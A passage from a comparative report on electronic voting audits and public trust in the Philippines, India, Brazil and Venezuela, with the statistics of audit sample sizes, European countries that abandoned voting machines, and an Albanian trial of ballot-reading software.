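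The government did not accept the result that the records showed. The Carter Center withdrew its mission two days after the vote and said that the election could not be considered democratic. The CNE had not published the station results when the Center issued its final report in 2025. González left for Spain in September 2024 after prosecutors obtained a warrant for his arrest, and Maduro began a new term on 10 January 2025. A year later, US forces seized Maduro in Caracas and took him to New York to face drug charges. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president.

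## How much checking is enough: the audits compared

Hand counts in the Philippines, India and Venezuela have ranged from five stations per district to more than half of all machines, and Brazil has no paper to count. Whether a count is large enough depends on how widespread a fault would have to be to matter and which contest the check is meant to protect.

### The chance of missing a fault

Suppose that a share $p$ of polling stations reported wrong results. If auditors pick one station at random, the chance that they pick a sound one is $1-p$. If they pick $n$ stations, the chance that all of them are sound, so that the audit finds nothing, is about

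$$P(\text{miss}) \approx (1-p)^n$$

Auditors never pick the same station twice, so the true chance of missing a fault is slightly lower than the formula gives. In an Indian assembly segment with 250 stations, 25 of them faulty, five checks miss the fault 58.8% of the time, compared with 59.0% by the formula. If only 2% of the stations are faulty, five checks miss the fault 90% of the time. A thousand checks across a whole country would miss a fault in 1% of stations about once in 23,000 attempts.

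The table applies the formula to the audits in the three countries with paper. The last two columns give the chance that an honest random sample of that size contains no faulty station.

| Audit | Stations checked | 1% of stations faulty | 10% of stations faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines 2010, whole country | 1,092 | 0.002% | Almost zero |
| Philippines 2010, one district | 5 | 95% | 59% |
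| Philippines 2025, whole country (planned) | 762 | 0.05% | Almost zero |
| India 2019, whole country | Over 20,000 | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| India 2019, average parliamentary seat | About 37 | 69% | 2% |
| India, one state assembly seat | 5 | 95% | 59% |
| Venezuela, August 2004, whole country | 150 | 22% | Almost zero |

An audit can therefore be very strong for the country as a whole but nearly useless for a single seat. A bad software release or a faulty batch of memory cards would affect stations everywhere, and the national sample would catch it. A fault in a single town shows up only if the sample includes that town's stations. In Rosales, the ballots were counted only after a lawsuit.

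The larger the margin, the larger a fault has to be to change the result. Reversing a lead of $m$ means moving votes equal to $m/2$ of the total from one candidate to the other. If stations are equally large, at least a share $m/2$ of them would have to be faulty, even if every vote at a faulty station changed sides. Chávez won by 18 points in 2004, so at least 9% of stations would have had to be wrong, and 150 random checks would miss that less than once in a million times. That sample was large enough, and the reasonable doubts about it concerned how it was drawn and the custody of the boxes. Five checks give much less protection in an Indian state assembly seat with a ten-point margin, where a fault in 5% of stations could reverse the result and the checks would miss it 77% of the time.

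The formula also assumes that auditors can recognise a station with a wrong count. That is easy in India, where the paper slips should match the machine count exactly. In the Philippines in 2010, hand and machine counts matched exactly in only 80% of the tallies, so auditors had to decide which differences were normal and could have missed a small, deliberate shift.

### The argument over 479 machines

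India has had the most detailed public argument about sample size. In 2018, the ECI asked three experts how many machines it should check against their slips. The Pioneer's *Indian Statistical Institute submits report on VVPAT sample size to EC* names them as Abhay Bhatt of the Indian Statistical Institute, Rajeeva Karandikar of the Chennai Mathematical Institute and Onkar Prasad Ghosh of the government's Central Statistics Office. They recommended checking 479 machines nationwide. The ECI gave their report to the Supreme Court in March 2019, when opposition parties were asking for slips to be counted for half of all machines. According to The Wire, the ECI presented it as a report by the Indian Statistical Institute, although the Institute had no terms of reference for the work.

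If 2% of machines are faulty, the probability that 479 random checks miss them all is $0.98^{479}$, or about 0.00006. The report's confidence level of 99.9936% is the probability of finding at least one faulty machine.

The 2% is harder to justify. Karandikar (2025), in *Statistical validation of EVMs via VVPAT*, says that it came from "loose calculations" about what a fraudster would need. He reasons that changing a national result would require tampering with perhaps 20% of the machines in at least 25 constituencies. But 20% of the machines in 25 of 543 constituencies is only about 0.9% of the country's machines. At that rate, 479 checks would miss the fraud about 1.2% of the time, which is still a good test but weaker than the report claimed. The assumption of 25 constituencies also fails if a government's majority depends on two or three close seats.

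Critics complained that 479 was a tiny fraction of more than a million machines. In response, PIB's *General Election*, a set of official questions and answers from the Indian government's press bureau, states that accuracy depends mainly on a sample's absolute size, not its share of the population. This is correct, and demands for a check of 10% or 50% usually came without any calculation. But critics also objected that the whole country was the wrong population.

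Three other statisticians at the Indian Statistical Institute developed that objection in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Electronic Voting Machines and VVPATs* (Bandyopadhyay, Maulik and Roy, 2019), which compares the 479 checks to quality control in a pencil factory. Such checks can show that a week's production is sound, but each Indian constituency elects its own member. If a constituency has 1,500 machines and 2% of them are faulty, the report's own model requires about 350 checks there, or about 200,000 nationwide.

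They also reject the uniform 2%, because the number of machines checked should depend on the margin. In their example, two constituencies each have 1.5 million voters. If the winner leads by 150,000 votes, checking 150 machines is enough. If the lead is 15,000, it takes about 950, because a fraudster would need to corrupt only seven or eight machines to change the result. Samples of these sizes leave roughly a one-in-3,000 chance of missing the fraud. If a 5% chance were acceptable, the numbers would fall to about 60 and 470. India now checks about 37 machines in an average seat, which is fairly close to 60 but far below 470.

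Bandyopadhyay and colleagues also point out that the number of machines checked per parliamentary seat depends on how many assembly segments the seat contains. At five stations per segment, the check covers 25 machines in an Uttar Pradesh seat with five segments and 200 in Mizoram's single seat, which has 40. If 2% of machines were faulty, the check would miss the problem about 60% of the time in the Uttar Pradesh seat and 2% of the time in Mizoram.

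Karandikar calculates that if all the slips match in five stations per segment, faults must affect less than 0.25% of the country's machines. This is good evidence that no nationwide fault or fraud chose the government. His critics' figures show, however, that the check gives little reassurance to the loser of a close seat. According to Supreme Court Observer, the ECI told the Supreme Court that its 20,600 stations exceeded the recommended 479, but that comparison does not address the concern of a candidate who lost by 500 votes.

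### Letting the margin decide

A risk-limiting audit has no fixed sample size. Before it starts, the law or the election authority sets a risk limit, $\alpha$, the largest acceptable chance of confirming a wrong winner. Officials then draw ballots at random and read them by eye until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. If it never is, they count every ballot, and the hand count replaces the machine result.

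*Auditing Indian Elections* (Mohanty, Akinyokun and colleagues, 2019) explains the stopping rule for ballot polling, the simplest version, which needs nothing from the machines except their reported totals. Suppose the machines report 55% for candidate A and 45% for B, and the risk limit is 5%. Officials keep a score that starts at 1. Each ballot for A multiplies the score by 0.55/0.50, or 1.1, and each ballot for B multiplies it by 0.45/0.50, or 0.9. They stop when the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit.

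If the contest was really a tie, the score's gains and losses balance on average, like a gambler's money in a fair game, so a score that starts at 1 has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. If B really won, the chance is even lower. The audit therefore has at most a 5% chance of confirming a wrong winner, whatever caused the error.

If A really did get 55%, the score tends to grow. With a margin $m$, the logarithm of the score rises per ballot by an average of

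$$\frac{1+m}{2}\ln(1+m)+\frac{1-m}{2}\ln(1-m)\approx\frac{m^2}{2}$$

It has to reach $\ln(1/\alpha)$, so the average number of ballots is about

$$n\approx\frac{2\ln(1/\alpha)}{m^2}$$

For the 55–45 contest, $m$ is 0.10 and $\ln 20$ is about 3, so $n$ is about 600 ballots. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues, 2018) gives the same number, and 2,400 for a five-point margin. A one-point margin needs about 60,000. The approximation is close to experimental results. For a 60–40 contest with a 10% risk limit, *ClipAudit* (2017) gives 115 ballots from the formula and an average of 119 from experiments.

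These are averages, and an unlucky draw requires more ballots. Ottoboni and colleagues suggest starting with two to four times as many ballots to have about a 90% chance of finishing in one round. Using the 2016 US presidential results, *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020) puts a first round with that chance of finishing at 86 ballots in Hawaii, where the margin was 35 points, and 7,227 in Arizona, where it was under four. A newer stopping rule reduces these to 68 and 5,204.

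The size of the electorate matters little unless the contest is both small and close. In simulations by Ottoboni and colleagues, a race decided by one point needs a sample of about 1.7% of ballots if ten million people voted, but 62% if 100,000 did. A close race for mayor in a Philippine town would need something near a full hand count, though a town has few ballots to count.

Auditing a close contest takes far fewer ballots if officials can compare each paper ballot with the machine's own record of that ballot. The number of ballots then grows with $1/m$ instead of $1/m^2$. Under the rule that Mohanty and colleagues describe, an audit that finds no errors at a 5% risk limit takes about $6.2/m$ ballots, or 620 for a one-point margin instead of 60,000. Indian machines do not produce such records. Mohanty and colleagues suggest sorting the slips into bundles by candidate, as Denmark does with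 its ballots, and checking random slips against the bundle labels. But sorting all the slips by hand is most of the work of counting them, so in India the idea makes sense mainly with machine sorting.

Their more original proposal concerns the government as a whole. A party needs 272 of the 543 seats for a majority. If it reportedly won 300, the national outcome can be wrong only if the result was wrong in at least 29 of those seats. The audit therefore has to rule out 29 wrong results at once, which takes less evidence per seat than ruling out each one alone. Their method combines the evidence $P_c$ from each seat, where a small value means that the reported result is unlikely to be wrong:

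$$X^2=-2\sum_c \ln P_c$$

With 29 seats and an overall limit of 5%, $P_c$ only has to fall to about 0.27, instead of 0.05, in every seat the party won. This requires checking fewer than half as many slips per seat, but it confirms only who governs, not who won each seat.

None of the four countries runs an audit of this kind. The Philippines, India and Venezuela set their sample sizes in advance and had no rule for increasing them when the margin was small. Mohanty and colleagues judged that checking even 5% of Indian polling stations would not give strong evidence that the results were correct.

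Brazil cannot run a risk-limiting audit because it lacks paper records that voters can verify. IFES's *Risk-Limiting Audits* (2021), a guide by an international non-profit that advises election authorities, lists such records among the prerequisites. Lula won by about 1.8 points in 2022, so with paper records, an audit with a 5% risk limit would have needed an average sample of about 18,500 slips out of more than 100 million votes. The wider margin of 2026 would have needed about 4,700. Brazil's test votes cannot replace such an audit because they give a losing candidate no evidence of what voters chose.

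The method took years to become practical. Hall, Miratrix and colleagues ran four pilots in 2008 and concluded that it was still too complex for routine large-scale use (*Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California*, 2009). Texas began its first mandatory statewide audit in November 2026. Texas officials say that 16 states already use the process (Radcliffe, *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*, 2026).

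Georgia's audit that month shows that a risk-limiting audit can also be large. Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026) reports that officials took six days to hand-count 1,050,204 ballots in 600 batches, covering 20 contests. Georgia has to count so many because it checks the machine totals for whole batches rather than the records of single ballots. Stark (2023), the statistician who introduced risk-limiting audits, calculated that the state's 2022 audit counted more than 231,000 ballot cards when a method that uses the machines' records more fully would have needed about 1,300.

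### Who draws the sample and who publishes the result

All these formulas assume a random draw, so an authority that wants to cheat will start by rigging the draw. Georgia, Texas and Pennsylvania use dice. In Georgia, randomly picked state employees rolled 20 ten-sided dice in public (WSB-TV, *Georgia election 2026*, 2026). Pennsylvania used the same kind of roll in 2022 to produce a 20-digit seed (Walker, *Here's how we know the election results will be accurate*, 2026). Anyone can enter the seed into the published program and get the same list of ballots. In Venezuela in 2004, by contrast, a member of the CNE supplied the seed, so the program, though sound, could not guarantee a random draw.

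The timing of the random draw matters as much as its randomness. Ottoboni and colleagues warn that someone who learns the random seed before officials have fixed the order of the ballots might be able to make the audited ballots support a dishonest result. They propose starting the audit at the polling station on election night, before the ballots travel. COMELEC had much the same plan in 2010 but lost the advantage by drawing the stations late. It also left 350 remote neighbourhoods out of the draw, so the audit could not have revealed faults there, however large the sample.

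An audit also needs the power to change the result. India's audit has this power at individual stations, because the paper count prevails wherever it differs from the machine count. But a mismatch does not require officials to check more stations in the same seat. The 2019 experts had proposed checking 128 more machines after one mismatch and another 110 after a second. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues objected that these machines could come from completely different constituencies. A risk-limiting audit handles this better because the additional ballots come from the contest in doubt. In the Philippines, the law did not let the 2010 audit delay the declaration of winners, so a losing candidate would have had to go to court over a serious mismatch.

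The people who check should not answer to the people who built the system. Hand counts have an advantage because party agents can watch them without the supplier's help. India's memory checks do not meet this standard because the manufacturers' engineers carry them out. Brazil's arrangement doesn't either, because one court writes the software and organises the test votes.

India's 2019 results show how poor publication can waste a good audit. Right after the count, the ECI reportedly said that the slips had matched at all 20,625 machines. It set up a team to investigate mismatches only after the media had reported at least seven, according to The Quint's *EC Sets Up Team to Probe EVM-VVPAT Mismatch During 2019 LS Polls*. An unnamed ECI official later put the number at eight, in ThePrint's *Just 8 EVM-VVPAT machines recorded vote mismatch in Lok Sabha polls*. The eight mismatches involved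 51 of about 12.5 million votes, and the official blamed human error. Yet the 2024 Supreme Court judgment mentions only one discrepancy, and Karandikar wrote in 2025 that every machine had matched.

Eight small mismatches in more than 20,000 checks would be an excellent record. The totals may differ because they use different definitions. For example, the ECI may leave out cases where officials forgot to delete test votes. A table with both counts for every station checked would have settled the matter in 2019.

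The ECI still faces disputes of this kind. In November 2026, Deccan Chronicle's *Vote Count Mismatches Found In 51 Seats In 2024 Polls* (2026) reported that the Reporters' Collective, a group of Indian journalists, had found discrepancies in the ECI's records. A day later, the ECI issued seat-by-seat rebuttals of social media claims that the votes polled and the votes counted did not match, according to IANS's *EC issues detailed fact-check, rejects claims of vote discrepancies in multiple constituencies* (2026). The paper-slip sample cannot resolve this dispute because it compares slips with machine counts, not one set of official totals with another.

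Texas law requires officials to publish audit results within days of finishing the audit, and Georgia released its report the day its audit ended. COMELEC never published its 2010 audit. Venezuela's hand count was much larger, but in 2024 the CNE published no station results to compare it with.

### The case against counting more

Election authorities object to larger audits because of delay, cost and human error. The ECI told the Supreme Court in 2019 that checking half of the machines would delay the results by about six days. The Wire called this estimate deliberately exaggerated and noted that India was already spreading the voting over seven phases. Georgia took six days to check a million ballots, which suggests that the work is manageable, though Indian officials would have had to count several hundred million slips. An authority can also publish provisional results on the night, so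 that only the final confirmation is delayed.

Although cost is a good reason not to count half of all slips everywhere, it is a weak reason not to count more in close seats. If the count rose equally in every seat, most of the extra work would go to landslides, where a few hundred slips would be enough. Sample-size formulas do understate the work, because 600 random slips may be in 600 different boxes, and somebody has to find, open and reseal each one. Counting whole boxes is simpler, but it requires counting far more slips for the same confidence.

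*Differences Between RLA Methods* (2020), by the US non-profit Verified Voting, warns that audits of whole batches may suffer from hand-counting errors, whereas in ballot polling people only have to read one ballot at a time. The errors are usually small. Georgia's hand counts differed from the machine counts on about 0.02% of the votes checked, and India's in 2019 differed on about 0.0004%. Differences this small can decide only the very closest races, where officials can count the same paper again in front of both sides.

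Some critics reject sampling altogether. Radcliffe reports that after the Texas announcement, the former television correspondent Lara Logan called the audit "worse than useless" and asked for a count of all the paper, and the podcaster Joe Oltmann wrote that "a dice roll is not an audit". The Democrat James Talarico had won the Senate race by 12 points, and a ballot-polling audit with a 5% risk limit would need about 400 ballots on average to confirm his win. Texas can still order a full hand count if the sample leaves doubt. Logan also wanted checks on whether the voters were eligible, which neither a partial nor a full count of ballots can show.

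A full hand count is not necessarily more convincing either. Mohanty and colleagues argue that the public can follow a small sample in detail but can hardly tell whether thousands of teams have counted every slip correctly.

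## What the countries show together about speed, suppliers and trust

| | Philippines | Brazil | India | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time from decision to nationwide use | 14 months (March 2009 to May 2010) | Six years (1994 to 2000) | 15 years (1989 to 2004) | Six months (February to August 2004) |
| Pilot or phase-in | One region in 2008, on other equipment | Three elections, larger cities first | Trials in 1982–83, then stages from 1998 | None for this machine |
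| Who controlled the software | Dominion, through Smartmatic; Miru in 2025 | Contractors at first, the TSE since 2006 | Two state-owned companies | Smartmatic until 2017, then Ex-Clé and the CNE |
| Paper record | Ballots marked by hand | None | Printed slips, at every station by 2019 | Printed slips since 2004 |
| Routine audit | Hand count at a sample of stations | Test votes on a sample of machines | Slip count at five stations per assembly segment | Slip count for about half of the machines |
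| Main dispute | Memory cards in 2010, later the supplier's conduct | No paper to recount | Whether insiders could rig the machines; since 2025, mainly voter rolls | The 2004 recall vote and the missing results of 2024 |

India's timeline in the table starts on 15 March 1989, the date that New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, gives for the law that allowed voting machines. It could also start in 1977, when India's chief election commissioner proposed a machine.

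Four countries are too few to separate one cause from another. Venezuela and the Philippines had the two fastest rollouts, but they also used the same private supplier, and many people in each country already distrusted the election authority. Still, the table is enough to test the common claims that haste causes failure, that state ownership ends a government's dependence on suppliers, and that good audits produce trust.

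### Haste

The Philippines supports the first claim, since a rushed timetable nearly ruined the 2010 election. Venezuela moved even faster, yet the best evidence indicates that its machines counted correctly in 2004. India took 15 years and avoided any nationwide breakdown, but its opposition parties are demanding a return to paper ballots.

In both fast rollouts, haste harmed the checks more than the machines. COMELEC dropped several safeguards and ran its audit late, and in Venezuela officials counted fewer than half of the boxes selected for the election-night audit. An authority that is behind schedule still needs machines to hold the election, so it drops the checks that matter only if the machines are wrong. Suppliers can also build machines faster than thousands of poll workers, auditors and party agents can learn a new routine.

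Brazil's first stage was rushed too, but most voters still used paper. The share of a country that relies on a system when it is first used probably matters more than how many months went into preparing it.

Extra time helps only if someone uses it to add a way to check the result, and neither Brazil nor India did this during its phase-in.

### Who owns the system

State control spared Brazil and India the licence disputes and supplier lock-in that troubled the Philippines. Brazil's TSE can change manufacturers and keep its software. When COMELEC changed suppliers for the 2025 election, it had to replace the whole system. It leased 110,000 machines and related equipment from Miru for 17.99 billion pesos, VERA Files reported.

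The drawback is that the owner then vouches for its own product. Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Entrevista* (2026), published three months before the October election, says the system has been free of fraud since 1996. TRE-AM (2025), a security briefing by the electoral court of Amazonas state, lists eight guarantees of a correct result. The first is the machine's national design by the electoral courts themselves, and audits come seventh. The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral also rejected one person's proposal for an "auditable vote" in the 2026 election rules. The proposal was vague, but the court had also written the software that an audit would have tested.

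In India, suspicion is directed at the government. Lokniti, a Delhi research programme that surveys voters, asked people to what extent the Election Commission of India was working under pressure from the central government. The South First's *Trust deficit* (2025) reports that 21.7% answered "completely" and 31.4% "somewhat". The question was about the commission, but the central government also owns the two companies that build the voting machines.

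In Venezuela, however, a private supplier once acted as a check on the state. Smartmatic publicly contradicted the CNE's turnout figure in 2017, which would have been much harder for a state-owned company to do. This is not a reliable safeguard, since Smartmatic spoke up only after 13 years of business with the CNE, which then replaced it with a company closer to itself.

Ownership therefore determines who can delay an election or raise the price, but not whether anyone independent can inspect the system. Brazil came closest to allowing independent inspection with its public attack tests, although the TSE sets the rules for those too.

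### Do audits produce trust?

Indian voters' trust in the Election Commission of India (ECI) fell even though officials were checking more votes. By 2019, the paper trail covered the whole country, and the routine slip count had grown fivefold. The Wire reported that in Lokniti's surveys, the share of voters with little or no trust in the ECI rose from 11.6% in 2019 to 22.2% in 2024. In Lokniti's 2025 survey of several states and Delhi, only 28.6% had "great" trust in the commission. Between 2019 and 2025, high trust fell from 57% to 17% in Madhya Pradesh and from 60% to 21% in Delhi, according to The Wire. Sanjay Kumar, Lokniti's co-director, said in an interview in The Wire that the rise in people with no trust at all was especially telling, because few had given that answer in 2019.

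These surveys asked about the commission, which also manages the voter rolls, the main subject of dispute in 2025. Trust in the machines may have held up better. The Hitavada's *Karnataka survey reveals 81% people trust electoral process* (2026) reports that more than 83% of respondents in that state trusted the electoral process and the machines. Karnataka's Congress government, whose leaders were attacking the machines, objected that it had not sanctioned the survey.

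The Philippines has the opposite combination of modest audits and high approval. After the 2010 election, a survey by the pollster Social Weather Stations found that voters and poll workers were generally pleased with the machines despite new kinds of problems, according to VERA Files. BusinessWorld's *8 out of 10 Filipinos believe May elections were credible* reported that in a June 2022 Pulse Asia survey of 1,200 adults, 82% believed that year's election results were accurate and credible, and 89% were satisfied with automation. After the 2025 vote, the pollster OCTA Research found that 86% of registered voters were satisfied and 3% were dissatisfied, according to GMA News. By then, COMELEC had cut its planned audit by a third.

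Satisfaction is not quite the same as trust, because people can like a quick count without having any view on its accuracy. In the OCTA survey, 96% said the machines made voting easier and 83% said counting was faster than in 2022. But in a survey from before the 2025 election, only 33% expected a completely clean and fair vote and 47% trusted COMELEC to be impartial, according to the Daily Guardian's *Filipinos Want Reform, Doubt Elections*. Among the reasons people gave for expecting unfairness, the accuracy of the machines (36% to 41%) came just behind vote buying (42% to 44%).

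Polls in Brazil show how much the wording of a question can matter. In July 2022, Datafolha asked 2,556 voters how much they trusted the electronic voting system, and 47% said a lot, 32% a little and 20% not at all (*Intenção de voto presidente*, 2022). During the same campaign, Instituto Opinião found that 25% trusted the machines a lot, 49% trusted them and 24% did not, according to Congresso em Foco. The share who distrusted the machines was similar in both polls, but the share who trusted them a lot was almost twice as high in Datafolha's. In August 2026, the head of the pollster Ideia said on television that Brazilians do not trust the machines (TV Cultura's *Brasileiros não confiam nas urnas eletrônicas*, 2026). By Datafolha's 2022 figures, that would be true of most voters only if those who trusted the system a little were counted as not trusting it.

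Longer series exist for trust in elections generally. Passos (2025), in *Contestação do sistema eleitoral e seu impacto na confiança das eleições presidenciais*, compared several of them. Two are regional surveys that ran in different years, and these are the shares of Brazilians who said they trusted elections:

| Survey | 2010 | 2014–15 | 2017 | 2020–21 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latinobarómetro | 54% | 38% | 26% | 37% | 41% |
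| AmericasBarometer | 48% | 25% | 23% | 40% | 40% |

Trust roughly halved between 2010 and 2017, while Brazilians kept voting on the same kind of machine and the TSE was inviting outsiders to try to break into it. Passos connects the fall with the street protests of 2013, the losing candidate's challenge to the 2014 result and the impeachment of President Dilma Rousseff in 2016. Trust then partly recovered while Jair Bolsonaro, as president, was attacking the machines. Neither the security tests nor Bolsonaro's attacks explain the national average very well.

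### Losing, and what leaders say about it

Bolsonaro's attacks seem to have affected who distrusted elections. Until 2020, Brazilians on the right generally trusted elections more than those on the left. Passos found the reverse from 2022 onwards. In the Brazilian Electoral Study's 2022 data, the odds of trusting elections were about ten times as high for Lula's voters as for Bolsonaro's. For example, if 40% of Bolsonaro's voters trusted elections, about 87% of Lula's voters would have.

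Losing, the usual explanation for such a gap, cannot fully explain why Bolsonaro's voters trusted Brazil's elections less. Simone Tebet also lost in 2022, in the first round, and her voters had about 12 times the odds of trusting elections that Bolsonaro's had. Bolsonaro had spent years alleging fraud, and *Você confia nas urnas eletrônicas?* (Silva, Oliveira and Ortellado, 2025) points out that he did so even after winning.

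Passos's data cannot prove that the allegations caused the distrust, since people who already distrusted elections may have been drawn to Bolsonaro. Tebet also endorsed Lula in the runoff, so many of her voters may have been content with the result. In 2018, the AmericasBarometer found almost no difference in distrust between supporters of Bolsonaro and those of his main opponent, which fits the idea that distrust grew during his presidency.

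Experiments give better evidence on cause. Berlinski, Doyle and colleagues found in *The Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections* (2023) that showing Americans unfounded claims of fraud lowered confidence in elections, mainly among Republicans. Adding fact-checks did not measurably undo the damage. Such claims are common in Brazil, where more than 45% of the false election content shared in recent cycles was about the voting machines, according to Carvalho's *Election fake news targets electronic voting, study says* (2026).

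Confidence can also move quickly with politics. The Center for Transparent and Trusted Elections (2026), at the University of California San Diego, found that 70% of Americans trusted the national vote count just before the 2024 presidential election and 77% just after it. By the winter of 2025–26, only 60% did, in a survey of 11,406 eligible voters. Trust fell 17 points among Republicans and 13 among Democrats, according to UC San Diego's *Trust in Elections Declines across Party Lines Ahead of 2026 Midterms* (2026). Counting methods could hardly have changed enough in a year to explain the drop.

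A visible check can even reduce trust. In *Voter Perceptions of Trust in Risk-Limiting Audits* (2021), Dalela, Kulyk and Schürmann told 105 people in the United States how many ballots a risk-limiting audit would examine, and the participants became less confident. When the margin is wide, the audit needs to examine few ballots, which looks careless to people who don't know the statistics. The study was small, but the Indian argument over 479 machines was similar.

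Audits may do more to persuade the people who have to decide whether to accept a result. Polls are a poor guide in Venezuela, where people who signed the recall petition faced reprisals, but the parties' behaviour is informative. The main opposition parties withdrew from the 2005 election, but in 2024, after years of slip counts in front of party agents, the opposition took part and trusted the machines to count correctly. It had other reasons to take part, including the hope of winning, so the counts explain only part of the change.

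### Trust and trustworthiness

A survey can measure whether people trust a voting system, but not whether the system is trustworthy, which means that it usually counts correctly and that somebody would find out if it miscounted.

Public trust often does not match how well the machines work. More than a thousand Philippine machines broke down on election day in 2022 (Rappler, 2022), but 82% of Filipinos trusted the results. They may well have been right, since a jammed scanner is not evidence of a wrong count, but a survey of trust cannot establish whether the count was correct. India's machines have passed more than 40,000 random checks against paper slips with very few mismatches, yet trust in the authority that runs them has collapsed in several states.

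Brazil is the hardest case to judge. The Brazilian Report's *The history of Brazil's electronic voting system* (2026) notes that the machines have been used in 16 nationwide votes without a documented case of fraud. This is some evidence against fraud by insiders, because 30 years of it would probably have produced a witness. But the system keeps no independent record of votes, so fraud or errors would leave few documents.

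Officials and politicians are tempted to use trust as a substitute for evidence. The Karnataka survey, for example, measured what people in the state think of the machines, but it can't be used to judge whether Priyank Kharge is wrong to ask for a technical audit. A government that aims only for trust can get it by advertising or by discouraging critics. Work on the checks is worth doing even if poll results never change, because the checks allow a court or an observer to determine which side is right.

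### Three countries that stopped

All four countries still vote on machines, so looking only at them makes automation seem more successful and harder to reverse than it is. Germany, the Netherlands and Ireland all gave up electronic voting machines within about two years of one another, and all three had bought them from the Dutch company Nedap.

German authorities first used voting machines in the 1999 European election, after the interior ministry had approved them, according to the Federal Returning Officer, who supervises federal elections. In the 2005 federal election, 39 voting districts had them (Library of Congress' *Germany* (2009)). Two voters then challenged their use (*Unconstitutional use of electronic voting machines* (2009)). The Federal Constitutional Court reasoned that democratic elections are public, so all essential steps must be open to public scrutiny unless another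 constitutional interest justifies an exception (*Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009)). If officials use machines, citizens must be able to check the casting and counting of votes "reliably and without special expert knowledge". In the court's view, official testing could not make up for the lack of such a check. The court left room for machines that keep a second, checkable record of each vote.

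The German court ruled against the voting machines without proof that any had miscounted, because it required the state to show that citizens could check the count. The 2005 result stood because nobody had shown errors, as EDRi's *No e-voting in Germany* (2009) explains. In India, the petitioners of 2024 had no proof of rigging either, and they lost, with the court giving great weight to the clean record of past checks. The rulings differ partly because India had paper slips by then and the German machines had none. The paperless Indian elections of 2004 and 2009 would probably have failed the German standard.

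In 2006, about 90% of Dutch voters used voting machines. That October, weeks before a parliamentary election, a campaign group called "We do not trust voting computers" showed on television that someone with brief access to a machine could replace its chips and control the results. The group also picked up radio signals that could reveal a person's vote from several metres away. The government found stronger signals from another company's machines and banned them about three weeks before the election. In 2007, an official commission judged that paper voting was easier for the public to check, and the government withdrew its approval of the machines. In 2008, it decided to use paper ballots marked with red pencils.

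Ireland tried its machines in three constituencies in the 2002 general election and planned to use them nationwide in June 2004. It appointed an independent commission only a few months before the 2004 vote. The commission could not vouch for the system's accuracy and secrecy in the time available, and the government postponed the launch. It abandoned the machines in 2009 and sold them as scrap in 2012 for about €70,000, after spending more than €50 million on the project.

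### Why they could stop

Going back to paper was easy to organise in Germany and Ireland, where most polling stations had never left it. The Netherlands had nearly abandoned paper, but a Dutch voter marks one name on one ballot, so poll workers could count by hand the same night. A Philippine voter can mark about 30 names across roughly ten contests, and a full hand count would bring back the delays that the machines ended. Ireland, however, kept hand counting even though its voters rank the candidates, which makes the count slow.

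People outside the election administration could also stop the project. They included a constitutional court in Germany, an independent commission in Ireland, and campaigners in the Netherlands who were free to take a machine apart on television. When Hari Prasad helped do the same in India, the police arrested him. The timing of the German judgment also helped, as it came six months before the next federal election and removed nobody from office.

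The most important difference is probably how voters saw paper ballots. None of the three countries that dropped voting machines had bought them to end widespread fraud, so returning to paper did not bring back an old danger. Brazilians associated hand counting with *mapismo*, and the TSE could reasonably argue that handling paper again would bring it back. Indians associated paper ballots with booth capturing, and Filipinos remembered the 2004 election. A country that trusts its hand counts can treat a security flaw as a reason to stop using machines, but a country whose hand counts are discredited has to weigh the flaw against the fraud it already knows.

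The countries that kept their machines started with worse hand counts, so they may have kept the machines because the alternative was bad rather than because the systems were good. The three withdrawals also don't show that Brazil or the Philippines would have been wise to stop. Adding three countries does not make the sample fair, because all seven drew the attention of courts, hackers or protesters. Countries that automated quietly, or considered automating and declined, leave much less to study.

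Despite those limits, the German standard is useful because it applies to a system whatever the country's history. Brazil meets it for adding up results, since anyone can compare a posted tally sheet with the published figures, but not for recording votes. India and the Philippines have paper records that citizens can understand, but count them at few stations. Venezuela comes closest at the polling station. In 2024, ordinary people there used tally sheets and smartphones to check the national result without expert knowledge, but the government stayed in power.

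## Governments putting AI into core functions: cases so far

Election authorities have begun to try AI on work they once gave to voting machines, and other parts of government are adopting AI faster. Most of these projects are too new to have a full record. The most complete accounts of failure come from two older benefit systems, in Michigan and Australia, which followed fixed rules rather than learning from data.

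### Ballots in front of a camera in Albania

Albania's electoral code requires the Central Election Commission to try any new voting technology in 3% of a district's polling stations before using it everywhere. In 2025, the commission ran such a trial of software that reads ballots from images, in one of five municipalities that were electing mayors. Staff held each ballot up to be scanned, the software recorded the vote, and officials also counted the ballots by hand.

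The software was accurate at first, according to Mechanics of Democracy Lab's *Country Profile*, a case study by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy. Then tired staff began to hurry, and the software recorded votes twice when they moved the ballots too quickly. The commission had to post people beside the staff to slow them down. The software also missed valid votes, for example when a tick was slightly too large. It became less accurate as staff handling the ballots wore away the lines on the tables that the scanning relied on.

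The final result matched the manual count almost 100%, but supervisors were present while the software ran. Even so, the trial was well designed. The commission could check the software against a full hand count, whereas COMELEC's mock elections in 2010 had no such comparison. The trial also included exhausted staff and worn tables, which a laboratory test would probably not have included.

Party representatives urged Albania's election commission to delay the AI-assisted results to avoid creating distrust. The commission's head, Ilirjan Celibashi, still considers counting the most useful role for AI in elections, according to Euronews Albania's *Artificial Intelligence in the 2027 Elections*. He expects it to save time but not to reduce staff, because somebody still has to show each ballot to the camera.

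Most other electoral authorities that use AI use it further from the count. Fernández Gibaja (2025), in *Why Electoral Authorities Need an AI Framework*, writes that nearly one in three authorities already use AI in some form and that vendors have approached more than 60%. He runs International IDEA's digital programme, which has worked with authorities from more than 70 countries. International IDEA's *What does electoral AI look like in practice?* lists uses such as chatbots for voters, identity checks, social media monitoring and managing results. Australia's electoral commission does not use AI for voting or its other core work, and must publish which AI tools it uses and why, according to International IDEA's *From pilot to policy*. Much of this evidence comes from the authorities themselves, so it probably understates the failures.

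### India's list of suspect voters

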